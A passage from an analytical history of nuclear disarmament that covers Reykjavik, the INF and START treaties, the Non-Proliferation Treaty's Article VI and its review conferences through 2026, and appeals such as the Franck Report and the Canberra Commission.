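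Their public positions also limited what they could accept. Reagan said that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI and that his conservative critics were already attacking him. That promise constrained him more than anything he had said about abolition. Gorbachev said that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test a space defence while he destroyed missiles.

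Gorbachev soon softened his position. His scientists had told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a missile defence cheaply, and on 30 October he and the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and at ground sites, though not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton think it was already too late for a deal, because the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan. Even an agreement signed at Reykjavik would not have bound Britain, France or China, and the Senate would still have had to approve a treaty. Agreement on the word "laboratory" might have brought deep cuts sooner, but it is hard to believe it would have brought abolition by 1996.

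### Allies, generals and the cost of zero

Without consulting the other NATO members, Reagan had come close to giving up the weapons on which the alliance's strategy depended. When he had asked them in February about Gorbachev's plan, only the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, supported total elimination. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wrote that a nuclear-free world would favour the East. In November she visited Reagan at Camp David, and they issued a statement that reaffirmed nuclear deterrence and gave priority to a medium-range missile treaty, a 50 percent cut in strategic weapons and a ban on chemical weapons.

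Earlier that month Reagan had ordered the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to plan for the elimination of ballistic missiles by 1996. In the order he did not mention what he and Shultz had said about abolishing all nuclear weapons, and he required a plan that added neither risk nor cost. Carlucci reported to the president in *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles* that the Chiefs had replied that they could avoid added risk or added cost, but not both.

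The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* gives the Joint Chiefs' estimate that keeping the risk at its 1986 level without nuclear missiles would cost about $388 billion on top of a defence budget that already grew by 3 percent a year after inflation. Most of the extra money would go on bombers and cruise missiles, air defences and conventional forces. Shultz answered that this came to about $30 billion a year, and that the government could present it to the public as the cost of escaping a terrible threat. The Chiefs had an interest in a high estimate, but the difficulty they had found was real, because nuclear missiles were cheap compared with the forces that would have to replace them.

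The Chiefs were much easier to persuade about smaller steps. When they met Reagan to discuss Reykjavik, they accepted both the medium-range proposal and the 50 percent cut in strategic weapons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Joint Chiefs Meeting with the President*. The plan to abolish ballistic missiles may have made these steps seem moderate by comparison, which would be a radical flank effect. But Reagan and Gorbachev had already agreed in principle to a 50 percent cut in Geneva in 1985, so the Chiefs might well have accepted it without Reykjavik.

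### The treaties of 1987 and 1991

At first Gorbachev refused to sign anything on medium-range missiles without a deal on strategic weapons and SDI. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom he had just released from internal exile, publicly urged a separate agreement in early 1987. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev persuaded him with a more tactical argument. On 25 February, Yakovlev told him that if he wanted a strategic treaty while Reagan was in office, he had to sign a medium-range one as soon as possible. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February. Like the negotiators of the 1963 test ban, he made progress by separating the smaller measure from the larger one.

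The Soviet generals resisted the concessions made for the treaty. In April 1987 Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to include the SS-23, or Oka, a new missile with a tested range of 400 kilometres, although the treaty was to cover ranges from 500 kilometres upwards. The two men kept Akhromeyev out of the discussion, and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". Soviet papers show that the Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres and that officials considered not telling the Americans. Gorbachev was able to replace Sokolov in May, after a young West German landed a light aircraft next to Red Square. The plan to abolish nuclear weapons had constrained the generals only weakly, if at all, since they had proposed giving up every such weapon by 2000 but still fought to keep the Oka.

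Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were based, and so went further than the zero option. Savranskaya and Blanton give the number of missiles that each side destroyed:

| | Intermediate range (1,000–5,500 km) | Shorter range (500–1,000 km) | Total |
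|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |
| Both | 1,566 | 1,126 | 2,692 |

Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* explains that the shorter-range missiles had to be eliminated within 18 months and the rest by 1 June 1991. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles and bases and allowed five types of on-site inspection, including observation of the missiles' destruction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each country also kept up to 30 inspectors outside a missile plant in the other to check vehicles as they left, with the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah. The treaty allowed far more inspection than Khrushchev had been willing to accept in 1961.

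The treaty did not need the near-perfect verification that Schelling and Halperin thought a total ban would require, because both sides still had thousands of longer-range warheads. Inspectors could also treat any missile of the banned class as a violation without counting how many were legal. Both countries could remove and keep the warheads from the banned missiles. The United States formally withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after years of accusing Russia of violating it, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* records.

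The strategic treaty took until July 1991, when Gorbachev and Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I. It limited each country to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, the numbers the two sides had agreed on overnight in Reykjavik. The real cuts were smaller than 50 percent because Gorbachev had also accepted a rule there that counted a bomber full of gravity bombs as a single warhead. The INF inspections served as a model for START, and when they ended in 2001, American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under the newer treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001).

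### Rival explanations

Reagan and Gorbachev's wish to abolish nuclear weapons only partly explains the arms cuts, though many of their admirers credit it for them. Shultz, one of those admirers, invoked Reykjavik with three other former officials in their 2007 appeal. The diaries and transcripts leave little doubt that both leaders were sincere, since they expressed this wish in private and against the advice of their own officials. Their sincerity helps explain why they eliminated a class of missiles instead of settling for a ceiling, and why Gorbachev accepted such unequal cuts in what he regarded as a first step towards a nuclear-free world. But they held the same beliefs at Reykjavik and left without an agreement. Their wish also does not explain START I very well, because Bush signed it without sharing Reagan's hope of eliminating nuclear weapons.

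Economic strain gave Gorbachev a strong reason to want some agreement. Chernyaev's diary entry of January 1986 describes the arms race as a burden the country had to shed in order to recover. But economic strain does not explain the timing, because the economy had been slowing for years while Gorbachev's predecessors continued to build missiles. It also does not explain why he began with medium-range weapons, since the Soviet Union had already paid for the Oka, for example, and destroying it was expensive.

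Supporters of NATO's deployments argue that strength forced the Soviet Union to make a deal. The Pershing II frightened Soviet leaders, who thought it could reach Moscow within minutes, and Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". Without the new missiles, the United States would have had little to trade for the SS-20s. But the first effect of the deployments was to end the talks in 1983. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had the opposite of its intended effect. The Soviet position changed only after Gorbachev took over, and the Pershings don't explain many of the changes, including those on inspections and the Oka missile.

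The protest movements had most influence at the beginning. The largest in the United States, the nuclear freeze campaign, grew out of a 1980 appeal by the defence researcher Randall Forsberg for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour of a freeze. This public alarm and the European marches are a good explanation of why Reagan's government wanted a simple and popular offer in 1981. But the protesters did not stop the deployments, and their movements had shrunk by the time Gorbachev made his concessions. A freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place and kept the Pershings out, so the United States would have had nothing to trade for them. Campaigners could reply that they meant the freeze as a first step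 towards reductions, and that public pressure kept Reagan interested in negotiating. The second claim is plausible but hard to test.

The deployments and Gorbachev's rise to power were probably both necessary for the INF Treaty, but the zero option determined what kind of treaty it would be. Some European officials feared that removing the missiles would weaken the American commitment to defend Europe. Some Americans had counted on the Soviets to refuse the zero option, which left Reagan unable to easily reject terms he had proposed himself. At Reykjavik, when Reagan suggested keeping some missiles, Gorbachev complained that he was backing away from his own zero option.

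Gorbachev's call for total abolition had a weaker and more mixed effect. Its first stage brought the Soviet Union close to the zero option in Europe, and the call led the American government to review its whole arms control policy. But Gorbachev could have made the same offer on medium-range missiles without proposing to abolish everything else. By tying that offer to the larger bargain, he delayed the treaty for more than four months after Reykjavik.

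## The disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made the pursuit of disarmament a legal obligation, so other governments could cite it whenever they thought the nuclear powers had fallen short. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their nuclear plants. In Article VI every member undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" relating to an early end to the nuclear arms race and to nuclear disarmament. They also undertake to negotiate a treaty on general and complete disarmament, the goal Khrushchev had put to the UN in 1959.

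### Who wanted Article VI

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted most of the treaty, and neither wanted to link it to disarmament. The political scientist Scott Sagan explains in *Good Faith and Nuclear Disarmament Negotiations* that they preferred a simpler treaty that failures in other arms talks could not damage.

The United States and the Soviet Union had to negotiate the treaty in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, where non-aligned countries held eight of the seats. France left its seat empty because President de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise, according to the U.S. Department of State. India and Sweden led the non-aligned countries that wanted to tie specific disarmament agreements to the treaty. One proposal would have delayed its entry into force until states had ratified a ban on all nuclear tests. The National Security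 Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* presents American memoranda on the non-nuclear countries' fear of "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". American negotiators therefore accepted that the treaty needed to place some obligations on the nuclear powers to look more balanced.

Mexico proposed the compromise, which required states to negotiate but not to reach an agreement. Moscow and Washington accepted it because they feared losing the treaty, and most non-aligned governments went along, though India and Pakistan did not. The American ambassador Gerard Smith explained that the clause did not commit the superpowers "to achieve any disarmament agreement", since nobody could predict how negotiations would turn out. On his reading, five governments would meet their obligation if they met every year and made serious proposals, even if they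 never agreed on anything.

When the UN General Assembly debated the finished treaty, the sponsors of a resolution on the treaty added that it "must be followed as soon as possible" by disarmament measures. Article VI did not bind the nuclear powers to a date, and the resolution could not do so either.

Some American officials never took the goal seriously. John Deutch, a former director of the CIA, wrote in 2005 that the United States had been unwise to commit itself to complete disarmament, "a goal it has no intention of pursuing". Smith's careful wording in the 1960s suggests that Washington had no plan to disarm completely then either.

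### The commitments of 1995, 1996 and 2000

Members review the treaty every five years. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* describes many non-nuclear states complaining at these meetings that other members stressed the obligations of non-nuclear states and neglected their rights. The nuclear powers replied that they were already doing everything they realistically could. The complaints had little force because the countries making them had nothing to withhold.

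That changed in 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ran out and members had to decide how long to extend it. The nuclear powers wanted it made permanent. They got this as part of a package that the Acronym Institute calls politically binding, and that one of its main promoters described as "permanence with accountability". The package set three disarmament aims:

- a treaty banning all nuclear tests, to be ready by 1996
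- early negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs)
- systematic efforts to reduce nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal

Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996, meeting their deadline. The deadline probably hastened the ban, though one might well have come anyway, since the United States had stopped testing in 1992 and the Cold War was over. This is the best evidence that the disarmament promise produced an actual measure. However, by making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, the non-nuclear states also gave up their chance to let it lapse.

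In July 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. As the Soviet arms control negotiator Roland Timerbaev noted, the judges unanimously found a duty to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and to bring them to a conclusion. This went further than Smith's reading, which endless talks would satisfy. But advisory opinions are not binding, and the court could not make anyone negotiate. Timerbaev expected the nuclear powers' performance to be the most acute issue at the 2000 review.

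At that review the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, as part of thirteen practical steps that all the members approved. The American ambassador, Norman Wulf, said there was "no doubt" that his country would seek to move forward on this agenda. The main steps fared as follows:

| Step agreed in 2000 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Bring the CTBT into force without delay | Not in force |
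| Hold no test explosions in the meantime | The five have announced none, though Washington accuses China of a secret test in 2020 |
| Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | No treaty |
| Preserve and strengthen the ABM Treaty | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Develop ways to verify disarmament | Some progress, including joint British and Norwegian trials |
| Eliminate all nuclear arsenals | No negotiations on doing so |

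The steps that survived best called for governments to keep refraining from something they had already stopped doing, or to fund research. Steps that needed the US Senate's consent, or limited a weapon a government wanted, did badly.

George W. Bush's administration, which took office in 2001, would not ask the Senate to approve the CTBT. In 2002 it signed a treaty with Russia that had no verification provisions. At the 2005 review, other governments, including American allies in the European Union, brought up the thirteen steps, but American officials did not mention them in their speeches. One official, Stephen Rademaker, had told a reporter that the steps reflected views "relevant to the year 2000". Another, Christopher Ford, later dismissed the complaints as "disarmament compliance fetishism".

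Sagan accepts Ford's legal point that a conference document is not a treaty, but argues that the Americans failed to act in good faith. In American contract law, good faith requires a party not to evade "the spirit of the bargain" and to respect the other side's justified expectations. The analogy explains the resentment well, although no court can apply American contract law to a treaty, and Sagan says that international lawyers disagree about what good faith means. The Bush government escaped rhetorical entrapment by saying that its predecessor's promise had expired.

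### Smaller arsenals and weaker limits

American officials have often cited reductions as proof that they are complying with Article VI. At the height of the Cold War, the United States and Russia had a combined 68,000 warheads, according to *Getting Back on Track to Zero Nuclear Weapons* (Giacomo, 2020). By January 2025 they had about 11,000, or 90 percent of the 12,241 held by all nine nuclear-armed states, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported by Geo News (2026). The end of their rivalry explains most of this fall of more than 80 percent better than Article VI does, since the Soviet arsenal kept growing for about sixteen years after the article came into force.

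The world total can also be misleading because it includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. Of the 13,410 warheads that Giacomo counts for early 2020, only about 9,320 were in military stockpiles. If a country dismantles 500 retired warheads and adds 200 new ones, the total falls by 300 while its usable arsenal grows.

The limits on these forces have been disappearing. New START, the 2010 treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) recounts that Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped complying with the verification rules. Russia later offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, but the two countries did not negotiate a successor. In the United States, a congressional commission recommended options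 for a larger arsenal in 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says that the Biden administration also appeared to be preparing for a possible expansion. China had roughly 300 warheads in 2020 and has been adding more faster than it ever had before.

### Whether disarmament wins cooperation

Supporters of Article VI make a practical argument as well as a legal one. They say other countries will do more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers move credibly towards zero. Sceptics reply that governments decide whether to build a bomb for reasons of their own, such as a dangerous neighbour.

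In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) tried to identify every argument for and against the claim that disarmament promotes non-proliferation. He sorted them into five groups (security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology) and compared the reasoning in each. He concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation, though many other factors matter too. In *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, an International Security policy brief, he called the likely effect modest.

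Knopf found that neither side's reasoning applies everywhere. Sceptics say that regional rivals drive proliferation, for example, but a regional rival may itself be one of the treaty's five nuclear powers. Indian leaders have often cited China's weapons as a reason for India's. He thought fairness was the best argument for a link. The nuclear powers ask other countries to accept stricter inspections and limits on making nuclear fuel, but have not fulfilled their own side of the bargain. Psychological research suggests that people who feel cheated may refuse to cooperate even when refusing hurts them. A government might therefore decline to support sanctions on a country suspected of building a bomb, even though it does not want that country to have one.

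This was an analysis of arguments, so it shows that a link is plausible but does not measure one. In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, Kroenig (2016) tested whether the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 was related to other states exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons, to their supplying sensitive nuclear technology, or to votes on non-proliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no evidence of a relationship with any of these, even when he measured the arsenal in other ways. He attributed states' decisions to other security, economic and political factors.

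Kroenig's result counts strongly against the idea that cutting warheads automatically discourages proliferation. It is weaker evidence against Knopf, who says that non-nuclear states judge the nuclear powers less by their warhead numbers than by whether they seem to intend to keep the weapons forever. Knopf thought ratifying the CTBT would be an especially powerful signal, but ratification would not change the warhead counts in Kroenig's data. The statistical test is also limited because every country faces the same American arsenal in any given year, so its size cannot explain why Pakistan sought a bomb and Sweden gave up the idea. The test has to rely on changes in the arsenal over time, and their effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that changed between 1945 and 2011.

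The US defence and energy secretaries warned in 2008 that some allies might build their own bombs without American nuclear protection. Knopf, who studied security guarantees, found that allies paid less attention to the size of the American arsenal than to their relationship with Washington and the extent of defence cooperation.

Predictions in the 1960s were that 20 to 25 states would soon have nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. Scheinman (2021) lists several reasons for this restraint, including a widely supported norm against proliferation, cooperation among the major powers and American security guarantees. Article VI may have strengthened the norm, but it can explain only part of the restraint.

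### Who owes what

Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, objected to treating disarmament as an obligation of the nuclear powers alone. Article VI applies to "each of the Parties". He argued that non-nuclear states should help pay for research on verification, punish violators more consistently and negotiate international controls on the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. He reasoned that no nuclear power will give up its last weapons if dozens of other countries could build a bomb within months. American allies could also stop asking for nuclear protection against non-nuclear attacks.

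In *Shared, But Not Equal Responsibilities*, Mohamed Shaker agreed that everyone should contribute but argued that the nuclear powers owe much more. In *Shared Responsibilities for Nuclear Disarmament*, Jayantha Dhanapala, who had presided over the 1995 conference, asked whether an elephant and an ant can share responsibility for their jungle. He compared the arrangement to asking the Maldives to share the burden of climate change with the industrial countries that caused it.

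Sagan is right about the text and about the final stages of disarmament. But the countries he asked to accept new restraints had already given up nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers had just spent several years disowning the steps they agreed to in 2000. His proposal would be easier to accept if the nuclear powers moved first, and he did say they should take the first steps to reduce their reliance on the weapons.

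### Three failed reviews

The 2010 review, held a year after President Obama endorsed the goal of zero nuclear weapons in Prague, agreed on a document, but the next three did not. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The 2026 review ended in New York on 22 May without a document. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) notes that three reviews in a row had never failed before.

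Of the two main disputes in 2026, only the one over Iran appears to have prevented agreement. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball, for *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), that the United States insisted on keeping a line that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it. Iran also objected that the conference president, Do Hung Viet, had dropped a passage about the US and Israeli bombing of Iranian nuclear sites that were under international safeguards. Viet chose not to put the text up for a decision. He said there were difficulties with more than one section, but called the line on Iran a very important reason.

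The dispute over disarmament had ended before that, with the nuclear powers getting most of what they wanted. China, Russia and the United States had accused one another in public, but Flatoff and Kimball report that all five worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. It shrank from 13 pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and last versions:

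| Subject | First draft | Last draft |
|---|---|---|
| New START | Call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor | No such call |
| Permanent extension of the NPT | Principle that it does not imply permanent possession of nuclear weapons | Removed or weakened |
| Modernising and expanding arsenals | Criticism | Removed or weakened |
| No first use of nuclear weapons | Included | Removed or weakened |
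| Test ban | Support for bringing the CTBT into force | Kept |
| North Korea | Call for denuclearisation | Removed |
| Iran | Findings that it had broken safeguards rules, and concern about attacks on its sites | One disputed line on nuclear weapons |

Most members supported the test ban strongly enough to defeat American attempts to remove it. On arms control in general, the last draft called only for "constructive dialogue" that could help future talks. A group of six non-nuclear states, including Ireland and Brazil, complained afterwards that they had been flexible and the nuclear powers had not.

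The conference would probably have adopted this weakened text if Iran and the United States had settled their dispute. The American delegate said he had been ready to accept it. Its adoption would have been reported as a success, although the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) found no meaningful new steps on disarmament in it. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that anger over Article VI is destroying the treaty, just as agreement would have been poor evidence that the nuclear powers were keeping their promise. The one real loss for disarmament was a plan for members to question the nuclear powers in person about their national reports at the next review, in 2031.

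Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes from the three failed reviews that reviews should not focus on regional issues, even though they cannot ignore them. This would make agreement easier, but the Middle East proposal that blocked agreement at the 2015 review stemmed from a resolution adopted with the treaty's permanent extension in 1995, so at least one of these regional disputes was about another unkept promise.

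### Politics before warheads

The pattern of regional disputes fits an argument made a year before the conference. In *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition*, Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida (2025) argue that preventing nuclear war depends more on political relations than on the number or type of weapons. They say that abolitionists often don't explain how Pakistan could trust India after disarmament, or how Estonia could feel safe from Russia, and that supporters of new weapons also neglect politics by assuming that leaders in a crisis will behave as rationally as deterrence theory requires.

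They describe a cycle in which better relations make it easier to limit weapons, and the limits then improve relations. When relations get worse, the limits weaken, and their loss adds to the mistrust. Russia's treatment of New START fits this second pattern, since Moscow said in 2023 that it could not separate arms control from the war in Ukraine.

Perkovich and colleagues advise supporters of disarmament to join people who still value deterrence in working for a more stable nuclear competition. Governments would accept that they cannot avoid being vulnerable to one another, limit missile defences, avoid plans for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces first, and cut arsenals that are far larger than deterrence requires. Perkovich and colleagues admit that much of this has little political hope at present, though more than abolition does. They also think hawks can turn calls for abolition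 against moderates by using the prospect of zero to portray anyone who favours restraint as naive, which is the backlash version of the radical flank effect.

In *No Losers*, Perkovich recalls the Cold War jibe that arms control is possible only when relations are good enough for nobody to need it. The same objection applies here, because advice to improve political relations first is least useful when the danger is greatest. The INF Treaty is a partial answer, since Gorbachev and Reagan improved relations through the negotiations. But a theory in which relations and weapons each affect the other is hard to test, because it fits almost any sequence of events. Its more useful implication for Article VI is that warhead totals are a poor measure of good faith, since two governments can dismantle old weapons while their relations collapse, as the United States and Russia did after 2014.

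### Whether the promise held the treaty together

The disarmament promise helped the treaty in its first decades and has hurt it since about 2005. In 1968 it gave non-aligned governments a reason to sign an unequal treaty, and in 1995 it helped persuade them to make that treaty permanent. The nuclear powers needed these governments' consent both times. Once the nuclear powers had it, they could break their 2000 commitments with few consequences, and each broken commitment made the next one less believable. Frustration with this was one reason 122 countries backed a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017.

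So far, the damage has been much greater to the review conferences and to trust than to membership. The NPT has 191 parties, and North Korea, the only country to have announced its withdrawal, did not leave over Article VI. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned after the 2026 conference that the treaty's five nuclear powers were wrong to assume that other countries would keep their obligations whatever the five did. Her warning may prove right, but a country that left to punish the United States or Russia would harm itself, partly by giving its neighbours a reason to build the bomb.

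## Appeals by scientists, generals and commissions, 1945 to 1996

Scientists, retired officers and independent commissions can't sign treaties or dismantle warheads, so their appeals change policy only by persuading people who can, either directly or by bringing together experts from rival countries.

### The Franck Report

On 2 June 1945 the physicist Arthur Compton briefed scientists in Chicago who were working on the American atomic bomb about the discussions of the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the weapon. The briefing prompted a burst of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. Nine days later a committee of seven, chaired by James Franck, completed a report.

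In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. Their larger aim was an international agreement to prevent nuclear war, with real controls, such as rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound mined. They thought only mistrust stood in the way of such an agreement, and that a country that had secretly built the bomb and suddenly used it would struggle to convince others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They therefore proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

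The committee also said that if international control was unlikely, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race early. The United States needed five or six years to build a substantial stockpile, and other countries would be slower to join the race if they did not know for certain that the bomb worked. The advice to hold a demonstration therefore depended on control being achievable, while the advice against a surprise attack on Japan applied in either case.

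The report was secret, and very few people could read it. Franck took it to Washington on 12 June, but it failed to change the decision to use the bomb. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed that it saw no alternative. The government released the report in early 1946, with some passages censored. The report was more successful in its forecast that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

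### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

Ten years later a group of scientists appealed to the public instead. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented their statement to reporters in London. Pugwash's *London launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) calls it one of the last public acts of Albert Einstein, who had died that April. Nine of the eleven signers already had Nobel Prizes. The signature of Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French communist, made the statement harder to dismiss as Western propaganda.

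*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Pugwash, 1955) called for the abolition of war. Its signatories argued that a ban on hydrogen bombs would not survive the outbreak of a war, because both sides would immediately start building them again. They would still welcome a ban "as a first step", since it would reduce tension and the fear of a surprise attack. They accepted that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty" but offered no plan for getting governments to agree to them.

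Their resolution was much more modest. It urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes. A government could make that acknowledgement without giving up any weapons.

The manifesto also called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes what followed. Russell addressed a conference in London that August, which a Soviet delegation attended, but organisational and political difficulties delayed the larger meeting for two years. He worked on it with two other British signatories, the physicists Joseph Rotblat and Cecil Powell. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted it in 1957 at his retreat in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and later conferences took the village's name. The Pugwash organisation says that the manifesto led directly to the first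 conference. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is convincing because the signatories asked for a conference and then organised one.

### What private contacts changed

Participants at Pugwash spoke only for themselves, so a Soviet physicist could discuss an idea with an American without committing Moscow to it, and then explain it to officials at home. Two political scientists have argued that contacts of this kind influenced arms control. In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), Emanuel Adler traced the idea of arms control to a community of American strategists and scientists. In his account, the US government took up their ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union and helped to produce the ABM Treaty of 1972. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista argued that Soviet scientists with access to the top leadership could have a large influence because power was so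 centralised.

At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed monitoring underground nuclear tests with sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes". That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy a test ban that would use such stations, along with two or three inspections a year. The scientists had probably influenced this offer, but the Americans wanted more inspections, and the less ambitious treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests.

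The contacts may have mattered more to the limits on missile defence. In the 1960s American scientists argued to their Soviet colleagues that defences would only encourage the other side to build more missiles. When Robert McNamara, the US Defense Secretary, made the same case at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that offensive weapons were the problem. In 1972 the Soviet government signed a treaty that limited missile defences.

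Conversations with Americans may well have helped change Soviet minds, but the Soviet Union had other reasons to sign. Its defence around Moscow had technical problems, and the United States had begun to build a system of its own. Either could have led the Soviet Union to accept limits without any advice from scientists. Adler and Evangelista therefore make a better case that the contacts spread the argument than that they caused the treaty.

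The manifesto's public goal of abolishing war contributed little to either treaty. The ideas that reached governments were technical and concerned limited measures. The goal did help start the meetings at which scientists discussed these ideas, but it may not have been necessary even for that. In 1958 American, Soviet and other governments sent experts to Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests, without first endorsing an end to war. Pugwash, however, could continue when official talks broke down.

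Evangelista (2009), in *Nuclear Abolition or Nuclear Umbrella?*, cites research suggesting that meaningful limits on nuclear weapons have required popular mobilisation, and he counts the test ban as an example. He also describes how Western peace researchers and their Soviet counterparts worked together on proposals to restructure armed forces, many of which diplomats and leaders later adopted. The two explanations are compatible, since public alarm can make a government want an agreement while experts supply the terms.

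### The Canberra Commission

Paul Keating, the Australian prime minister, set up the Canberra Commission on the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons in November 1995, while France was conducting unpopular nuclear tests in the Pacific. He warned that there should be "no illusions about the difficulty of the task" (PM Transcripts, 1995). *Thirty years on* (Peace and Health Blog, 2026) suggests that the government may also have hoped to placate opponents of nuclear power and weapons, as Australia was considering exporting more uranium.

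The 17 commissioners included Rotblat, who had signed the manifesto in 1955, and McNamara. They also included General Lee Butler, who had commanded all American strategic nuclear forces until 1994, and Field Marshal Lord Carver, who had headed the British armed forces. *Cancel the alert, say old warriors* (1996), an Associated Press report in The Independent, called them an unlikely alliance of former Cold War hawks and doves. Gareth Evans, the foreign minister, told the commissioners at their first session that their task was to persuade governments. In that speech, *Achieving a World Without Nuclear Weapons* (1996), he twice added that they should make the case for elimination "if it can be made".

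They decided that it could. In its report of August 1996, the Canberra Commission (1996) asked the five recognised nuclear powers to commit themselves "unequivocally" to eliminating their weapons, and to start acting on this in 1997. It also proposed six immediate steps:

- take nuclear forces off alert
- remove warheads from missiles and other delivery vehicles
- stop deploying short-range nuclear weapons
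- end nuclear testing
- negotiate further American and Russian cuts
- agree not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, or at all against countries without them

The commissioners argued that each step would immediately make war less likely, so a government could support the steps without believing in the goal of zero nuclear weapons. They considered setting a date for elimination but decided against it. Evans later conceded that they had chosen to "fudge" the question of timing.

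The appeal depended on one government's sponsorship, and Keating's government lost office in March 1996, before the report was ready. Evans (2000), in *The Canberra Commission On The Elimination Of Nuclear Weapons*, complains that the new government presented the report quietly to the UN and then did nothing to promote it, because it worried about the American reaction. Evans had helped to create the commission and belonged to the defeated party, but Peace and Health Blog gives much the same account.

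In June 1998 the New Agenda Coalition, a small group of non-nuclear states led by Ireland and New Zealand, quoted the Canberra Commission in a declaration that followed the commission's step-by-step approach. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution based on the declaration later that year. Eighteen countries voted against it, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Another 38 abstained, including Japan, Germany and Australia, which had set up the commission.

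The same coalition then pressed for stronger disarmament language at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review of 2000, where the nuclear powers gave their "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The wording is close to the commission's first demand, and the coalition plausibly links the two. This is the best evidence that any of the four appeals affected a commitment by governments. Here too, the goal changed governments' statements more than their actions.

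Governments have not implemented the commitment as a whole, but Peace and Health Blog is too harsh in concluding that they have implemented none of the commission's recommendations. None of the five has announced a nuclear test since 1996, and the United States and Russia negotiated further cuts. The commission deserves little credit for either, because negotiations on a test ban had begun before it first met and American and Russian arsenals were already shrinking.

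### The generals and the Senate

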